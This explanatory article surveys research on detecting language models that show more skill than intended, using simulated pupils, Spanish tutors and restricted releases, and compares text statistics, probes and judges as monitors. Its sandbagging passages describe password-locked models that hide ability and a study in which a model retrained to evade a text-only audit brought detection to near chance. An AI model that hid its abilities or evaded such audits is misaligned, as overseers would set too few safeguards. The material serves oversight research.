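# Using text statistics, probes and reasoning traces to detect when a language model exceeds its intended level

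## What it means for a model to exceed its intended level

Developers sometimes deploy a language model to work below its full ability. A model may play a pupil who gets sums wrong so that trainee teachers can practise, or tutor beginners in a language using only words that beginners know. An AI company may offer the public a version of its model that withholds skills in hacking or biology. In each case, somebody has decided how much ability the model should show, usually less than it has. The model exceeds its intended level when it shows more ability than intended.

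One such pupil is Raphael, a fictional third-grader played by a language model from a written profile. He comes from teacher-training research at the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, and *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) gives his full profile. Raphael cannot regroup, or borrow, because he does not know that a hundred can be exchanged for ten tens when a column has too little to subtract from. Instead, he subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column. He solves 325 − 74 by taking 4 from 5 and 2 from 7, then bringing down the 3, which gives 351 instead of 251. A teacher then asks how many apples would remain if someone took 30 from 325. Raphael's method gives 315, but the model answered 295, which is correct and which Raphael has no way of working out.

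The correct answer is a problem for the teacher, who is using the exercise to practise drawing out a child's thinking. The faulty rule that the teacher should have found disappeared between one question and the next. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (Song, Guo and Lin, 2026) describes a related problem when human students learn a subject by teaching it to a simulated novice. If the novice knows too much, the students may stop explaining and checking, and accept its answers.

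### The level, the breach and the monitor

The intended level is the most knowledge or skill that a deployment should show in a given domain. The domain usually has to be narrow. For example, "third grade" would be too broad for Raphael, who understands carrying in addition, can name the ones, tens and hundreds places, and knows subtraction facts up to 20 by heart, such as 18 − 9 = 9. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more formal version called an epistemic boundary. It specifies the concepts, strategies, representations and resources that a simulated learner can use at a given moment, and the gaps and misconceptions that cause the learner's errors.

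Over-competence, which researchers who simulate learners also call competence leakage, is output that shows knowledge or skill above the intended level. It is different from correctness, though the two are easy to confuse. Raphael's faulty method gives the correct answer to 325 − 14, 311, because no column needs regrouping. A wrong answer can also be over-competent, as when a pupil shows the ability to regroup by borrowing from the hundreds in 325 − 74, but then slips and answers 241. Whether an answer is over-competent can also depend on context. Raphael's profile lets him follow a teacher's directions for the current problem, provided he returns to his own method on the next one, so "295" would be acceptable if the teacher had just dictated the steps.

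An output-side monitor checks a model's replies, actions and written reasoning. The monitors that need the least computation use stylometric features, which are countable properties of writing such as the average number of words per sentence or the type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number of words). *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, uses both, along with the rate of hedging words such as "perhaps" and "might", and describes its features as requiring little computation. These features measure form, so they can't distinguish "You would have 295 apples" from "You would have 315 apples", since each is one sentence of five different words. A monitor built on such counts works only if over-competence changes the style of a reply along with its content.

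Many models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, as they work towards an answer. The trace counts as output, and it can contain what the reply leaves out. For example, a model might work out 295 in its trace and then give the teacher 315. Whether that is a breach depends on whether the intended level covers the trace. *HACHIMI-II* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) builds simulated pupils by asking a model to predict what a particular learner will do next, and argues that the model needs the correct solution to judge where the learner will go wrong. In such a system, correct working in the trace is part of the design, and a monitor that treated it as over-competence would repeatedly raise false alarms.

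A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on a model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes text. It is therefore not an output-side monitor, and running one requires access to the inside of the model, which customers who rent a model over the internet generally do not have.

Two rates measure how well any of these monitors works. The true-positive rate is the share of real violations that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags. Suppose a simulated pupil gives 1,000 replies, of which 100 exceed the level. A monitor that flags 80 of those 100 has a true-positive rate of 80%. If it also flags 45 of the 900 acceptable replies, its false-positive rate is 5%. Both rates are needed to judge a monitor, because one that flags every reply catches every violation but also flags every acceptable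 reply.

### How developers impose a level

The simplest way to make a model act at a lower level is to prompt it. The prompt tells the model whom to play and what that person does not know, but it does not remove any of the model's knowledge. Jiang and colleagues write that a role prompt names a level without modelling what the learner knows, so the model falls back on its own competence. Yuan and colleagues call this the competence paradox, because a model trained to be broadly capable and inclined to correct itself has to imitate someone who lacks both traits. The model cannot "unknow" a method such as regrouping, which the child it is playing may never have learned.

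Developers can also fine-tune the model by continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In *StudentSim* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues train each simulator on one real learner's records, then score it on other records from the same learner. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, but it may change what the model shows more than what it can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues train an extreme case, the password-locked model, which keeps its ability but does badly unless the prompt contains a particular trigger, such as a password.

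A more drastic approach is to remove knowledge after training. Song and colleagues do this with machine unlearning, which adjusts a model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain material. Their original model answered about 85% of multiple-choice questions about Python programming correctly. Accuracy fell below 50% after they used 40% of the questions on the target topics for unlearning. Further training then restored part of what the model had lost, so even unlearning removes knowledge only to a degree.

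Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, acted earlier, during training. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it, and nobody can recall it afterwards. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack-related material from training so that the release would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version that kept the material.

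The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training. That training would have raised the score by 57 points if no material had been removed. Removing material reduced the gain by fewer than ten points, so most of the ability remained.

Moonshot's stated aim defines the intended level relative to other free models. Moonshot reports that a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%, so its own release, at 81%, is within that level. A successful exploit by K3.1 Pro is therefore not evidence that the model exceeds its intended level, and that level will rise whenever someone publishes a stronger open model.

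The remaining option leaves the model unchanged and puts safeguards around it, such as a filter that blocks certain requests or replies. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that use the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to all users. Organisations with beneficial projects in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The intended level here depends on who is asking. A working exploit for a software flaw might be acceptable if Mythos gave it to an approved security firm, but a breach if Fable gave it to an anonymous user.

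### Three questions about the same pupil

An alarm about Raphael could mean that this output exceeded the level, that the model has an ability it is not showing, or that the model behind the service has changed. These are easy to confuse, but almost any combination of them is possible. In the earlier example of 325 − 30, regrouping is the only ability considered here.

| What happens | Does the reply exceed the level? | Is there hidden ability to regroup? | Has the model changed? |
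|---|---|---|---|
| A general model, with Raphael's profile in its prompt, answers 315 | No | Yes | No |
| The same model answers 295 | Yes | No, the reply shows it | No |
| A model that has lost regrouping through unlearning answers 315 | No | No | No |
| The operator swaps in a newer general model overnight, and it also answers 315 | No | Yes | Yes |
| The operator replaces the unlearned model with a general one, which answers 295 | Yes | No, the reply shows it | Yes |

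Three of these situations produce the answer 315, and a reader can't tell them apart from the reply alone. Testing whether regrouping is missing or merely hidden means trying to draw it out, perhaps with a different prompt or some extra training. Testing whether the model has changed requires replies from before and after the suspected change, but it doesn't require an intended level. A new model may set off a change detector by writing longer sentences, even though Raphael still makes the same column-by-column subtraction errors. An unchanged model can also answer 315 in the morning and 295 in the afternoon.

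Hidden ability is a fault in a test of dangerous skills. Sandbagging means performing below one's ability in a test while keeping the ability, and Taylor and colleagues worry that a model which does this could go into use with too few safeguards. A pupil simulator that answers 315, however, is doing what its operator asked. No monitor is needed to establish that Fable 5.2 has hidden ability, because Anthropic states that it is the same model as Mythos. The open question is whether anything in a given reply got past the safeguards.

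### Why a cheap check is attractive

Every reply has to be checked for whether it exceeds the intended level, and careful judgement takes a lot of work. To sort the breaches that human annotators had already found in 130 conversations, Xu and colleagues used four large language models as judges, and they still had to settle 22% of the cases by hand. No public service could treat all its traffic that way. An operator could judge a small sample instead, but a sample will miss most breaches if breaches are rare. Thorough testing before release can also miss breaches. Xu and colleagues found that known leaks generally recurred more often during a conversation than in answer to an isolated question, so a model playing a pupil may pass a written quiz but still exceed its level in a longer conversation with a teacher.

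Counting words and sentences takes almost no computation, so an operator can score every reply as it goes out and send only the suspicious ones to a slower, better judge. This first check does not have to be very accurate, but it has to do better than chance at detecting its target, and keep doing so if the model's behaviour shifts in response.

No published study appears to have tested whether simple text statistics can detect a model exceeding its intended level when someone has trained or instructed the model to evade them. The available evidence comes from related work. Research on simulated learners and language tutors compares outputs with an intended level, but mostly where nobody is trying to evade a check. Work on detecting model changes compares one batch of outputs with another. Studies of chain-of-thought monitoring look for many kinds of rule-breaking in reasoning traces, few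 of which concern a level of skill.

The closest direct evidence comes from work on sandbagging, where a model hides its ability. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) found that a text-only audit caught a fixed sandbagging model but fell to near chance once the researchers, who knew how the audit worked, retrained the model to evade it. This result may be too pessimistic for a simulated pupil that exceeds its level by accident, since nobody is trying to defeat the audit. It is more relevant to a restricted public model whose users or maker want the check to fail.

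## Writing down the intended level and labelling violations

A developer who wants to catch over-competence has to write down the intended level before choosing what to measure. The same answer can be acceptable from one simulated pupil and a violation from another, and sometimes only the working shows which it is. Cecilia, one of two other pupils Xu and colleagues studied alongside Raphael, is a first-grader who adds by drawing circles and counting on from whichever number she hears first. If a teacher asks for 2 + 6, she should start from 2 and count up to 8. If she starts from 6 and counts "7, 8", she gets the same answer by a shortcut she should not be able to use, because she does not know that 2 + 6 equals 6 + 2.

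Caleb, a fifth-grader, identifies a white powder by comparing five of its properties with a table of six known substances. He believes he must check all five before naming the powder. A model playing Caleb exceeds its level if it rules out the alternatives early and names baking soda after two or three checks. This over-competence would make Caleb's working shorter, so a monitor that flags long, elaborate replies would miss it.

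The developer also needs labelled examples, replies that someone has compared with the profile and marked as acceptable or as violations. Without them, the developer can't calculate a monitor's true-positive or false-positive rate. A developer who picks a statistic before labelling replies may also treat whatever it flags as over-competence.

### A short profile for Raphael

Besides the learner's knowledge and sources of error, Yuan and colleagues want a specification to state whether either changes during the interaction. Raphael's full profile has about ten rules. A shorter version is enough to label most of his subtraction:

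- Mastered: subtraction facts up to 20, the names of the place-value columns, and carrying in addition.
- Persistent misconception: in larger subtractions, he takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column.
- Out of bounds: borrowing, checking a subtraction by adding, and noticing that his method is wrong.
- Change: he follows a teacher's directions on the current problem, then returns to his own method on the next.

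The last rule would be wrong for other pupils. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) also tested a simulated third-grader called Neil, who thinks that a larger denominator makes a larger fraction. The teacher's job is to correct him, so he should answer correctly after a good explanation, although the same improvement would be a violation for Raphael.

Xu and colleagues divide over-competence into two kinds. In knowledge leakage, the model uses knowledge or a procedure that the pupil should not have. In metacognition leakage, it recognises a misconception, or learns, when the pupil should not. Under-competence means that the model does not show an ability that the pupil has. The table applies these labels to four invented replies.

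| Teacher's question | Raphael's reply | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 408 − 384? | "I'm writing it down. It's 184." | Acceptable | The smaller digit from the larger gives 1, 8 and 4 |
| What is 408 − 384? | "I'm writing it down. It's 24." | Knowledge leakage | The answer is correct and requires borrowing |
| Are you happy with 184? | "No, I shouldn't have taken the 0 from the 8." | Metacognition leakage | He notices his own misconception |
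| What is 17 − 9? | "I don't know how to do that." | Under-competence | He knows this fact by heart |

Raphael's full profile has him say "I'm writing it down" whenever he subtracts from a number above 20. A reply without the phrase breaks that rule, but the omission does not show too much knowledge. A reply can have both faults, as when the model correctly answered 295 for 325 − 30 and also skipped the writing-down step that the researchers expected. If a developer gives both faults the same label, a monitor trained on those labels may learn to detect the missing phrase. It would then pass a model that says the phrase but shows too much knowledge by borrowing correctly.

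Metacognition is harder to label than arithmetic, because a pupil who describes a faulty rule may be defending it. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) describe a pupil who gets 63 for 182 − 125. When told that this is wrong, the pupil asks why he can't subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column. The reply is faithful because he still holds the misconception. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, Raphael names the same rule as the place where he went wrong, which is metacognition leakage. The two replies use much the same vocabulary, so a labeller has to work out what the pupil believes about the rule.

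For arithmetic, a program can do some of the labelling. *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) turns 101 documented misconceptions into programs that compute the wrong answer a pupil would give and the steps leading to it. It builds on Brown and Burton (1978), who explained children's errors as small changes to a correct procedure. One program models a pupil who borrows but forgets to reduce the next column, and it gives 124 for 408 − 384. If Raphael gave this wrong answer, the most likely explanation would be that the model borrowed, which Raphael cannot do. The programs also choose digits for which the misconception produces a wrong answer, which avoids problems such as 325 − 14, where Raphael's method happens to work.

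Computing the expected answer matters because models often fail to give it. Chen and colleagues described a misconception to three large models in plain language and asked them to apply it. The models gave the expected wrong answer 47.5% of the time on average. A developer who accepted every wrong answer as good role-play would therefore pass many replies that do not fit the profile.

### What annotators found in 130 conversations

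The largest set of labelled leaks comes from Xu and colleagues, who examined 3,339 replies by simulated pupils in 130 conversations with human teachers. Human annotators had already marked 488 violations in these replies. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the pupil Cecilia, and its GPT-5.3-chat played Raphael and Caleb.

| Pupil | Replies | Violations | Knowledge leakage, share of violations | Metacognition leakage, share of violations |
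|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cecilia (adding) | 958 | 181 | 36.5% | 7.7% |
| Raphael (subtraction) | 1,768 | 251 | 66.9% | 12.4% |
| Caleb (mystery powder) | 613 | 56 | 55.4% | 10.7% |

The remaining violations were under-competence or did not fit any of these categories. Xu and colleagues describe over-competence as the predominant failing for all three pupils. This is clear for Raphael and Caleb, but the two kinds of leakage account for at most 44.2% of Cecilia's violations. Knowledge leakage was more common than metacognition leakage throughout, but this may reflect the teachers' questions, which the researchers did not control. If a teacher never asks "Are you sure?", the model has few chances to admit a mistake.

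Raphael's replies averaged only 5.2 words, which leaves a readability score or any other text statistic very little to work with.

When the four model judges sorted the violations into types, at least three of them agreed in 78% of cases, and a human who checked 30 of those cases agreed with the majority 93% of the time. These figures are encouraging, but they don't measure how well the judges would find violations unaided, as a monitor would have to. The judges already knew that a human had flagged the reply, and they could read the annotation.

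More detailed labels are also less reliable. Jiang and colleagues had three people label turns from real tutoring sessions. Their agreement on whether a turn was correct, incorrect or neither was 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on the cause of an error, such as a missing prerequisite or an irrelevant rule, was 0.66. A developer may get more consistent labels by asking "Did he borrow?" than by asking why he did.

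The 488 violations make up 14.6% of the replies, but this overstates the base rate because Xu and colleagues included only conversations with at least one violation. If these 130 conversations had come from a pool of 200 of similar length (about 26 replies each), with no violations in the others, the base rate would be about 9.5%. In a pool of 1,000, it would be about 1.9%. The base rate affects how many of a monitor's alarms are false. The selection affects the shares in the table less, because they are calculated from the violations alone.

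ETS's study of Neil comes closer to a base rate because it covered every transcript from its 28 participants. Neil's replies matched his intended knowledge profile 93.3% of the time. The other 6.7% includes replies that showed too little knowledge as well as too much, so the rate of over-competence could be lower. Neil and Raphael are also different pupils with different tasks, so there is no good reason to expect Raphael to have the same rate.

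### Known leaks recur more often in conversation

Xu and colleagues next tested whether known leaks by Raphael and Caleb would happen again. They took the teacher's question that came just before each leak and put it to a model in four ways. First, they asked the question alone, with GPT-5 rewording it if it made no sense out of context. Second, they included the earlier conversation in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. Third, they replayed the conversation as alternating turns, with the pupil's earlier lines shown as the model's own. Fourth, they restarted the conversation and let the model write all the pupil's replies, while GPT-5 adjusted the teacher's lines to fit.

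They ran each case three times. The table shows what share of the new replies from GPT-5.3-chat, the model that produced the original leaks, violated the profile.

| How the model received the question | Raphael | Caleb |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| Conversation in the system prompt | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| Conversation replayed as turns | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| Conversation generated afresh | 70.0% | 33.3% |

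Every question in the test had already caused a leak, so these percentages don't measure the chance that a new question will cause one. They are also consistent with samples as small as 20 cases for Raphael and 17 for Caleb, so a gap of a few points means little. The rise from 61.7% to 90.0% is harder to explain by chance, and most of the other models showed a similar pattern.

Xu and colleagues suggest that keeping up the misconception in conversation conflicts with responding helpfully to the teacher. The lower rates in the freshly generated conversations point to a possible second cause. The replayed conversations contained the original pupil's lines, perhaps including earlier leaks, and the model may have continued in the same way. Even in the fresh conversations, which are the closest to real use, leaks recurred more often than with the question alone.

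More capable models generally leaked less, but more reasoning did not help consistently. Xu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with its reasoning effort set to "none" and to "high". At the high setting, the model leaked slightly less when it saw only the question, but slightly more in all three conversational tests. The labels are too noisy to support firm conclusions from such small differences. At least three of the four judges agreed on 86% of the new replies, and when people checked about 200 of these, they agreed with the judges 81% of the time.

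Do and colleagues found the opposite relation with capability. They had seven models play pupils who had just given a wrong answer, and then gave each pupil one of three kinds of feedback. Targeted feedback addressed the pupil's actual misconception, misaligned feedback addressed a different one, and generic feedback said only that the answer was wrong. A faithful pupil should usually switch to the correct answer only after targeted feedback. The researchers measured this with a selective flip score:

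SFS = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

Here F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of pupils who switch to the correct answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. A score near zero means the content of the feedback makes almost no difference. On arithmetic problems, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, switched 73%, 68% and 59% of the time, for a score of 0.09. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B switched 96%, 94% and 93% of the time, for a score of 0.02, so almost any hint of an error was enough for it to solve the problem correctly.

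The two studies may conflict because they gave their models different information. Xu and colleagues provided a detailed profile, while Do and colleagues provided a student role and a wrong answer but not the misconception that caused it. A more capable model is probably better at following a written profile, but if it has only a wrong answer to go on, its extra ability may mostly help it find the correct answer. Either way, a test conversation should include a teacher who says only "That's not right, try again", because this gives Raphael no reason to discover borrowing.

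### Predicting the pupil instead of playing one

Role-play requires a model to hold back what it knows. HACHIMI-II, a prediction system by Jiang and colleagues, avoids this. A model first summarises the learner's earlier work and combines the summary with a similar profile from a library of one million generated personas. The model then predicts how the learner will handle the current question, including any error and the step where it will occur. Fixed rules convert this prediction into limits on the reply, such as one sentence containing one concrete error. The model writes the reply, and the system has it try again if the reply breaks the limits.

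One question concerned the average speed of a student who walks 300 metres at 10 metres per minute and returns at 15. The correct answer is 12, because the student covers 600 metres in 50 minutes. HACHIMI-II predicted that the learner would average the two speeds, and answered 12.5. The real learner also got the question wrong, while all three role-play systems used for comparison answered 12.

On three sets of test answers, HACHIMI-II matched the real learner on whether an answer was right or wrong 75%, 61% and 63% of the time. The best role-play systems matched 53%, 52% and 48% of the time. In the science section of Brazil's national secondary-school exam, the role-play systems were least accurate for the weakest third of students, who answered 22% of questions correctly. The role-play systems' simulations of these students scored 78% to 83%, while HACHIMI-II's scored 15%, slightly too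 low.

Jiang and colleagues also used two sets of real tutoring dialogues. On turns where the real learner made an error, role-play systems replied without one 82% to 93% of the time. HACHIMI-II made an error on 52% of these turns in one set and 76% in the other. It matched the learner's error in type, step and cause 31.5% and 56.5% of the time, compared with 17.2% and 11.0% for the best role-play systems.

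Some of this improvement came with added under-competence. In the second set of dialogues, only about a third of HACHIMI-II's errors fell on turns where the real learner had also made one. The system predicted each turn from the real conversation up to that point, so it never had to continue from its own earlier replies. The results therefore do not show whether it would stay in character through a long conversation of its own.

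The prompt for one of the role-play systems stated limits on the pupil's knowledge. In the first set of dialogues, this system reproduced 15.0% of real errors, compared with 15.7% for role-play without the limits. Labellers can judge dialogues against a written profile, but putting the profile in the prompt does not ensure that the model will follow it.

The same experiments show that a general score can miss leakage. When Jiang and colleagues removed the step that predicts the learner's state, agreement with real learners on whether a turn was correct, incorrect or neither rose from 0.66 to 0.74 in the first set of dialogues. But the share of real errors that the system reproduced fell from 31.5% to 9.9%. Most turns contain no error, so a simulated pupil who is nearly always right can score well overall.

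Sounding like a pupil is also different from making a pupil's mistakes. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately. GPT-4.1, prompted to act as a student, made the same error as the real student on about 2% of the turns where the student went wrong. A small Llama model fine-tuned on real dialogues did so on 6.6%, and its word overlap with the real replies was about twice GPT-4.1's. Further training lowered the share of matching errors to 5.3% but left word overlap unchanged at 0.32, so a check of wording alone would have missed the decline.

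Training on an individual's records can bring larger gains. In chess, the simulators in *StudentSim* chose the same move as the real player 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 when prompted to role-play.

### A benchmark for pupils with chosen gaps

A simpler test is to choose which skills a pupil lacks and then quiz the model playing that pupil. Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein (2026), in *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students*, assign each pupil a 1 for every skill the pupil has and a 0 for every skill the pupil has forgotten. Four fourth-grade skills give 16 possible pupils, and three fifth-grade skills give eight. Each pupil answers 100 multiple-choice questions, and the researchers compare the accuracy on each skill with its target of 1 or 0. The mismatch is the square root of the average squared gap. A pupil who answered half the questions on every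 skill correctly would have a mismatch of 0.5.

Prompts with only instructions, or only examples of right and wrong answers, gave almost no control, with mismatches between 0.46 and 0.59. Prompts with both reduced the mismatch to 0.08 for fourth grade and 0.12 for fifth, but results still varied by model. On skills the models were supposed to have forgotten, Anthropic's Claude kept 7.6% of its normal fourth-grade accuracy, while GPT-4o still answered 38% of the fourth-grade fraction questions correctly.

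The target of zero is questionable. Each question has four options, so a pupil who knew nothing and guessed would get about a quarter right. Claude got none of the fourth-grade fraction questions right when told to forget fractions. A real pupil might also score zero if a misconception led to a wrong option every time, but Apartsin and colleagues do not model misconceptions. The model probably worked out the right answers and avoided them.

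Their quiz is a useful first check because a program can score it and a model that fails it is unlikely to manage a conversation. But the quiz contains no dialogue, so a model that passes still needs testing with a teacher who asks follow-up questions, expresses doubt and moves on to new problems. For Raphael, the labeller would check at each turn whether he had borrowed or noticed his mistake, and whether the teacher had just told him what to do.

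## Scoring a single reply with text statistics

Text statistics take little enough compute to run on every reply, but they can detect over-competence only if it changes how the reply is written. Whether a given statistic would detect that change depends on what it measures.

### What each feature responds to

For a text with V different words among N in total, the type-token ratio (TTR) is:

TTR = V / N

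Repetition lowers it, and so does length, because even a writer with a large vocabulary has to reuse "the" and "is". Raphael's replies are so short that most of them would score close to 1 whether or not he borrowed.

Word entropy also measures variety, but it takes account of how evenly a text uses its words:

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

Here p(w) is the share of the text's words that are w, the sum runs over all the different words, and the result is in bits. Entropy is highest when no word repeats. It then equals log₂ N for a text of N words, so any five different words give 2.32 bits. Entropy can also change for reasons unrelated to a level. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) calculated it for each turn of long conversations between language models and found that vocabulary became less diverse over time.

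The Flesch-Kincaid grade estimates the US school grade that a reader needs in order to understand a text. Kincaid and colleagues derived it in 1975 for US Navy personnel:

Grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

Only long sentences and long words raise the grade. In a five-word reply, one extra syllable adds 2.4 grades, as when "It is a big ball" becomes "It is a heavy ball". The survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) warns that such formulas can give misleading results.

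Mean dependency distance (MDD) measures how far apart grammatically linked words stand. A program called a parser links each word, except the main one, to the word it depends on, known as its head. For a sentence of n words:

MDD = Σ |position of word − position of its head| / (n − 1)

In "The heavy ball falls", "the" is two places from "ball", "heavy" is one place from "ball", and "ball" is one place from "falls". The mean distance is 4/3, or about 1.33. Clauses that separate a subject from its verb raise the mean.

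Surprisal measures how unexpected a language model finds the words:

S = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(word | context)

A word to which the model gives a probability of 1/8 contributes 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/2 contributes 1 bit. This feature takes more compute than the others because it requires running a second model, though a small one will do. It is also the only one of the five that might reflect whether an answer is right. If the second model is given the question and can subtract, it should give "251" a higher probability than "351" as the answer to 325 − 74, so "251" should contribute fewer bits. But unusual phrasing also adds bits, and most of a reply is phrasing rather than the answer itself.

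### An expert answer that scores below a wrong one

Suppose a simulated physics pupil is supposed to believe that heavier things fall faster. The teacher drops two balls from the same height in a vacuum, one twice as heavy as the other, and asks which lands first. Here are two invented replies:

- Expert: "They land at the same time. One gets twice the pull, but it needs twice the pull to speed up as fast."
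- Beginner: "The heavier ball definitely arrives first. Gravity attracts heavier objects more powerfully, so they accelerate downwards more rapidly than anything lighter does."

| Feature | Expert, correct | Beginner, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 22 | 22 |
| Sentences | 2 | 2 |
| Syllables | 22 | 46 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Word entropy (bits) | 4.06 | 4.28 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 0.5 | 13.4 |

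The first reply exceeds the pupil's level because it correctly explains why weight makes no difference, though a six-year-old could read its words. The second reply fits the profile but scores at grade 13.4, which is university level. A monitor that flagged high scores would therefore block the second reply and miss the first. Flagging low scores would also fail, because the model could give the correct explanation in long words.

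The pair is contrived, but real tutoring replies show a similar split. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) compared replies by models and by people. The models came close to expert human tutors in teaching quality, but their replies were much longer and their style was harder to read than the experts'.

### Spanish tutors at three levels

The closest published use of these features on a level-limited model comes from language teaching, where the level concerns the language itself. In *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring*, Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan (2025) tested whether a prompt could keep an LLM Spanish tutor at a learner's level. They used the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR), whose six levels are A1 (beginner), A2, B1, B2, C1 and C2.

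The study used four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model played both tutor and student, with a separate chat history for each role. The tutor's prompt contained a level (A1, B1 or C1), an instruction to limit grammar and vocabulary to that level, and the CEFR's description of what a learner at that level can do. Every dialogue began with the student's "Hola" and ran for nine turns. Each model produced 30 dialogues per level, for a total of 360. If a tutor switched to English or Chinese, the program regenerated the reply.

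The researchers scored only the tutor's messages, using three Spanish readability formulas, message length, mean dependency distance and surprisal. The table shows average scores for the A1 and C1 tutors, calculated from the study's estimates. Fernández Huerta is a Spanish version of the Flesch reading-ease score, which uses the same two ratios as the Flesch-Kincaid grade but gives higher scores to easier text.

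| Model | Fernández Huerta, A1 → C1 | Length in tokens, A1 → C1 | Dependency distance, A1 → C1 | Surprisal, A1 → C1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 95.8 → 80.2 | 115 → 238 | 2.26 → 2.64 | 1.36 → 0.84 |
| Gemma | 97.3 → 80.5 | 93 → 256 | 2.35 → 2.52 | 1.83 → 1.28 |
| Mistral | 92.1 → 79.2 | 163 → 251 | 2.62 → 2.81 | 1.15 → 0.82 |
| Qwen | 100.5 → 88.2 | 100 → 266 | 2.16 → 2.51 | 1.49 → 1.36 |

Tutors prompted to write at C1 produced longer, less readable messages, with grammatically linked words further apart. All the differences in the table were statistically significant except Qwen's difference in surprisal. Surprisal fell as the level rose, so an alarm for text above the intended level should trigger when surprisal is too low, although a developer might expect advanced language to be more surprising.

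The averages hide that individual A1, B1 and C1 messages scored across largely the same range, which makes it hard to tell a single message's level from its score. A threshold set on one model could also fail on another, because Mistral's beginner tutor had a mean dependency distance of 2.62, higher than that of the advanced tutors built on Gemma and Qwen. The C1 tutors were also not very advanced, with readability scores that suit native Spanish speakers aged about 10 to 12.

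As the conversations went on, messages at all three levels generally became longer and harder to read, and the gaps between the levels narrowed. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan call this alignment drift, a gradual return to the way the model writes without constraints. The pattern had exceptions, such as Gemma's B1 tutor, whose messages became easier to read again near the end.

The study plots the drift but does not estimate its size. Its statistical models compare the three levels across all nine turns and leave out the turn number, so the differences in the table combine wider early gaps with narrower later ones. Two other factors don't rule out drift but could make it look larger than it would be with a real beginner. A reply to "Hola" is bound to be simple, and some rise in difficulty would be normal once a conversation has a topic. The student's prompt also did not mention a level,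 so an A1 tutor may have been answering a student who wrote fluent Spanish.

*Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch, 2025) found a similar pattern with real learners of Japanese. Six university students each held four six-turn spoken conversations with Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model. After each turn, they marked the words they didn't understand and reported whether they had followed the overall meaning. They followed 39.4% of the turns when the model was given a short prompt naming their level, and 58.3% when it was given a detailed prompt with an example dialogue and 100 expressions they knew. Under both prompts, the model's language became harder as the conversation continued.

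Jin and colleagues also tested which scores matched the students' reports. The share of words that a student had marked correlated with not following the turn at 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation for a Japanese readability formula was only −0.17. The comparison favors the word measure, because the same student supplied both the marked words and the verdict. An automatic monitor would have to guess from a vocabulary list which words a student doesn't know. Still, the readability formula's weak result is a reason for caution, because people design such formulas for this kind of task.

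### Keeping a tutor at its level

Drift also occurs outside language lessons. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews evidence that models depart from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, possibly because the opening prompt carries less weight as more text follows it. In the experiments in *Drift No More?* (2025), however, drift levelled off instead of growing without limit, and reminders of the goal lowered the point at which it settled.

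Most newer systems for language level measure the text as they produce it, and Jin and colleagues got their best result this way. At each step, a small classifier estimated which of the model's most likely next words would lead to a sentence at the right level, and the system made those words more likely. Students then followed 83.3% of the tutor's turns, and its language no longer became noticeably harder over time.

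Retcon, a technique from Google (Kogan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), changes only the prompt. A separate model measures the CEFR level of each earlier turn, and Retcon inserts that level before the turn as if it had been an instruction, so the conversation so far becomes a set of worked examples. In tests with an older Gemini model, the mean squared error fell from 1.62 with a plain prompt to 0.82 with Retcon, and to 0.54 when the prompt also included four example conversations. Overall, the typical miss fell from about 1.3 CEFR levels to 0.7. The model that labelled the turns also marked the results, so part of the improvement may be closer agreement with how that model assigns levels.

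Another approach is to check a finished reply and send it back if it is too hard. Rajaratnam, Gan and Sun (2026), in *Towards Reducing Foreign Language Anxiety Using Level-Appropriate Embodied Conversational Agents*, classify each sentence by CEFR level. A sentence at or below the learner's level earns one point, a sentence one level above earns half a point, and a reply passes if its average exceeds 0.66. A three-sentence reply with one sentence a level too high would score 0.83 and pass. With the filter, 87.4% of sentences fell within one level of the learner's, compared with 54.1% without it. Only three students took part, and only one noticed a difference in complexity.

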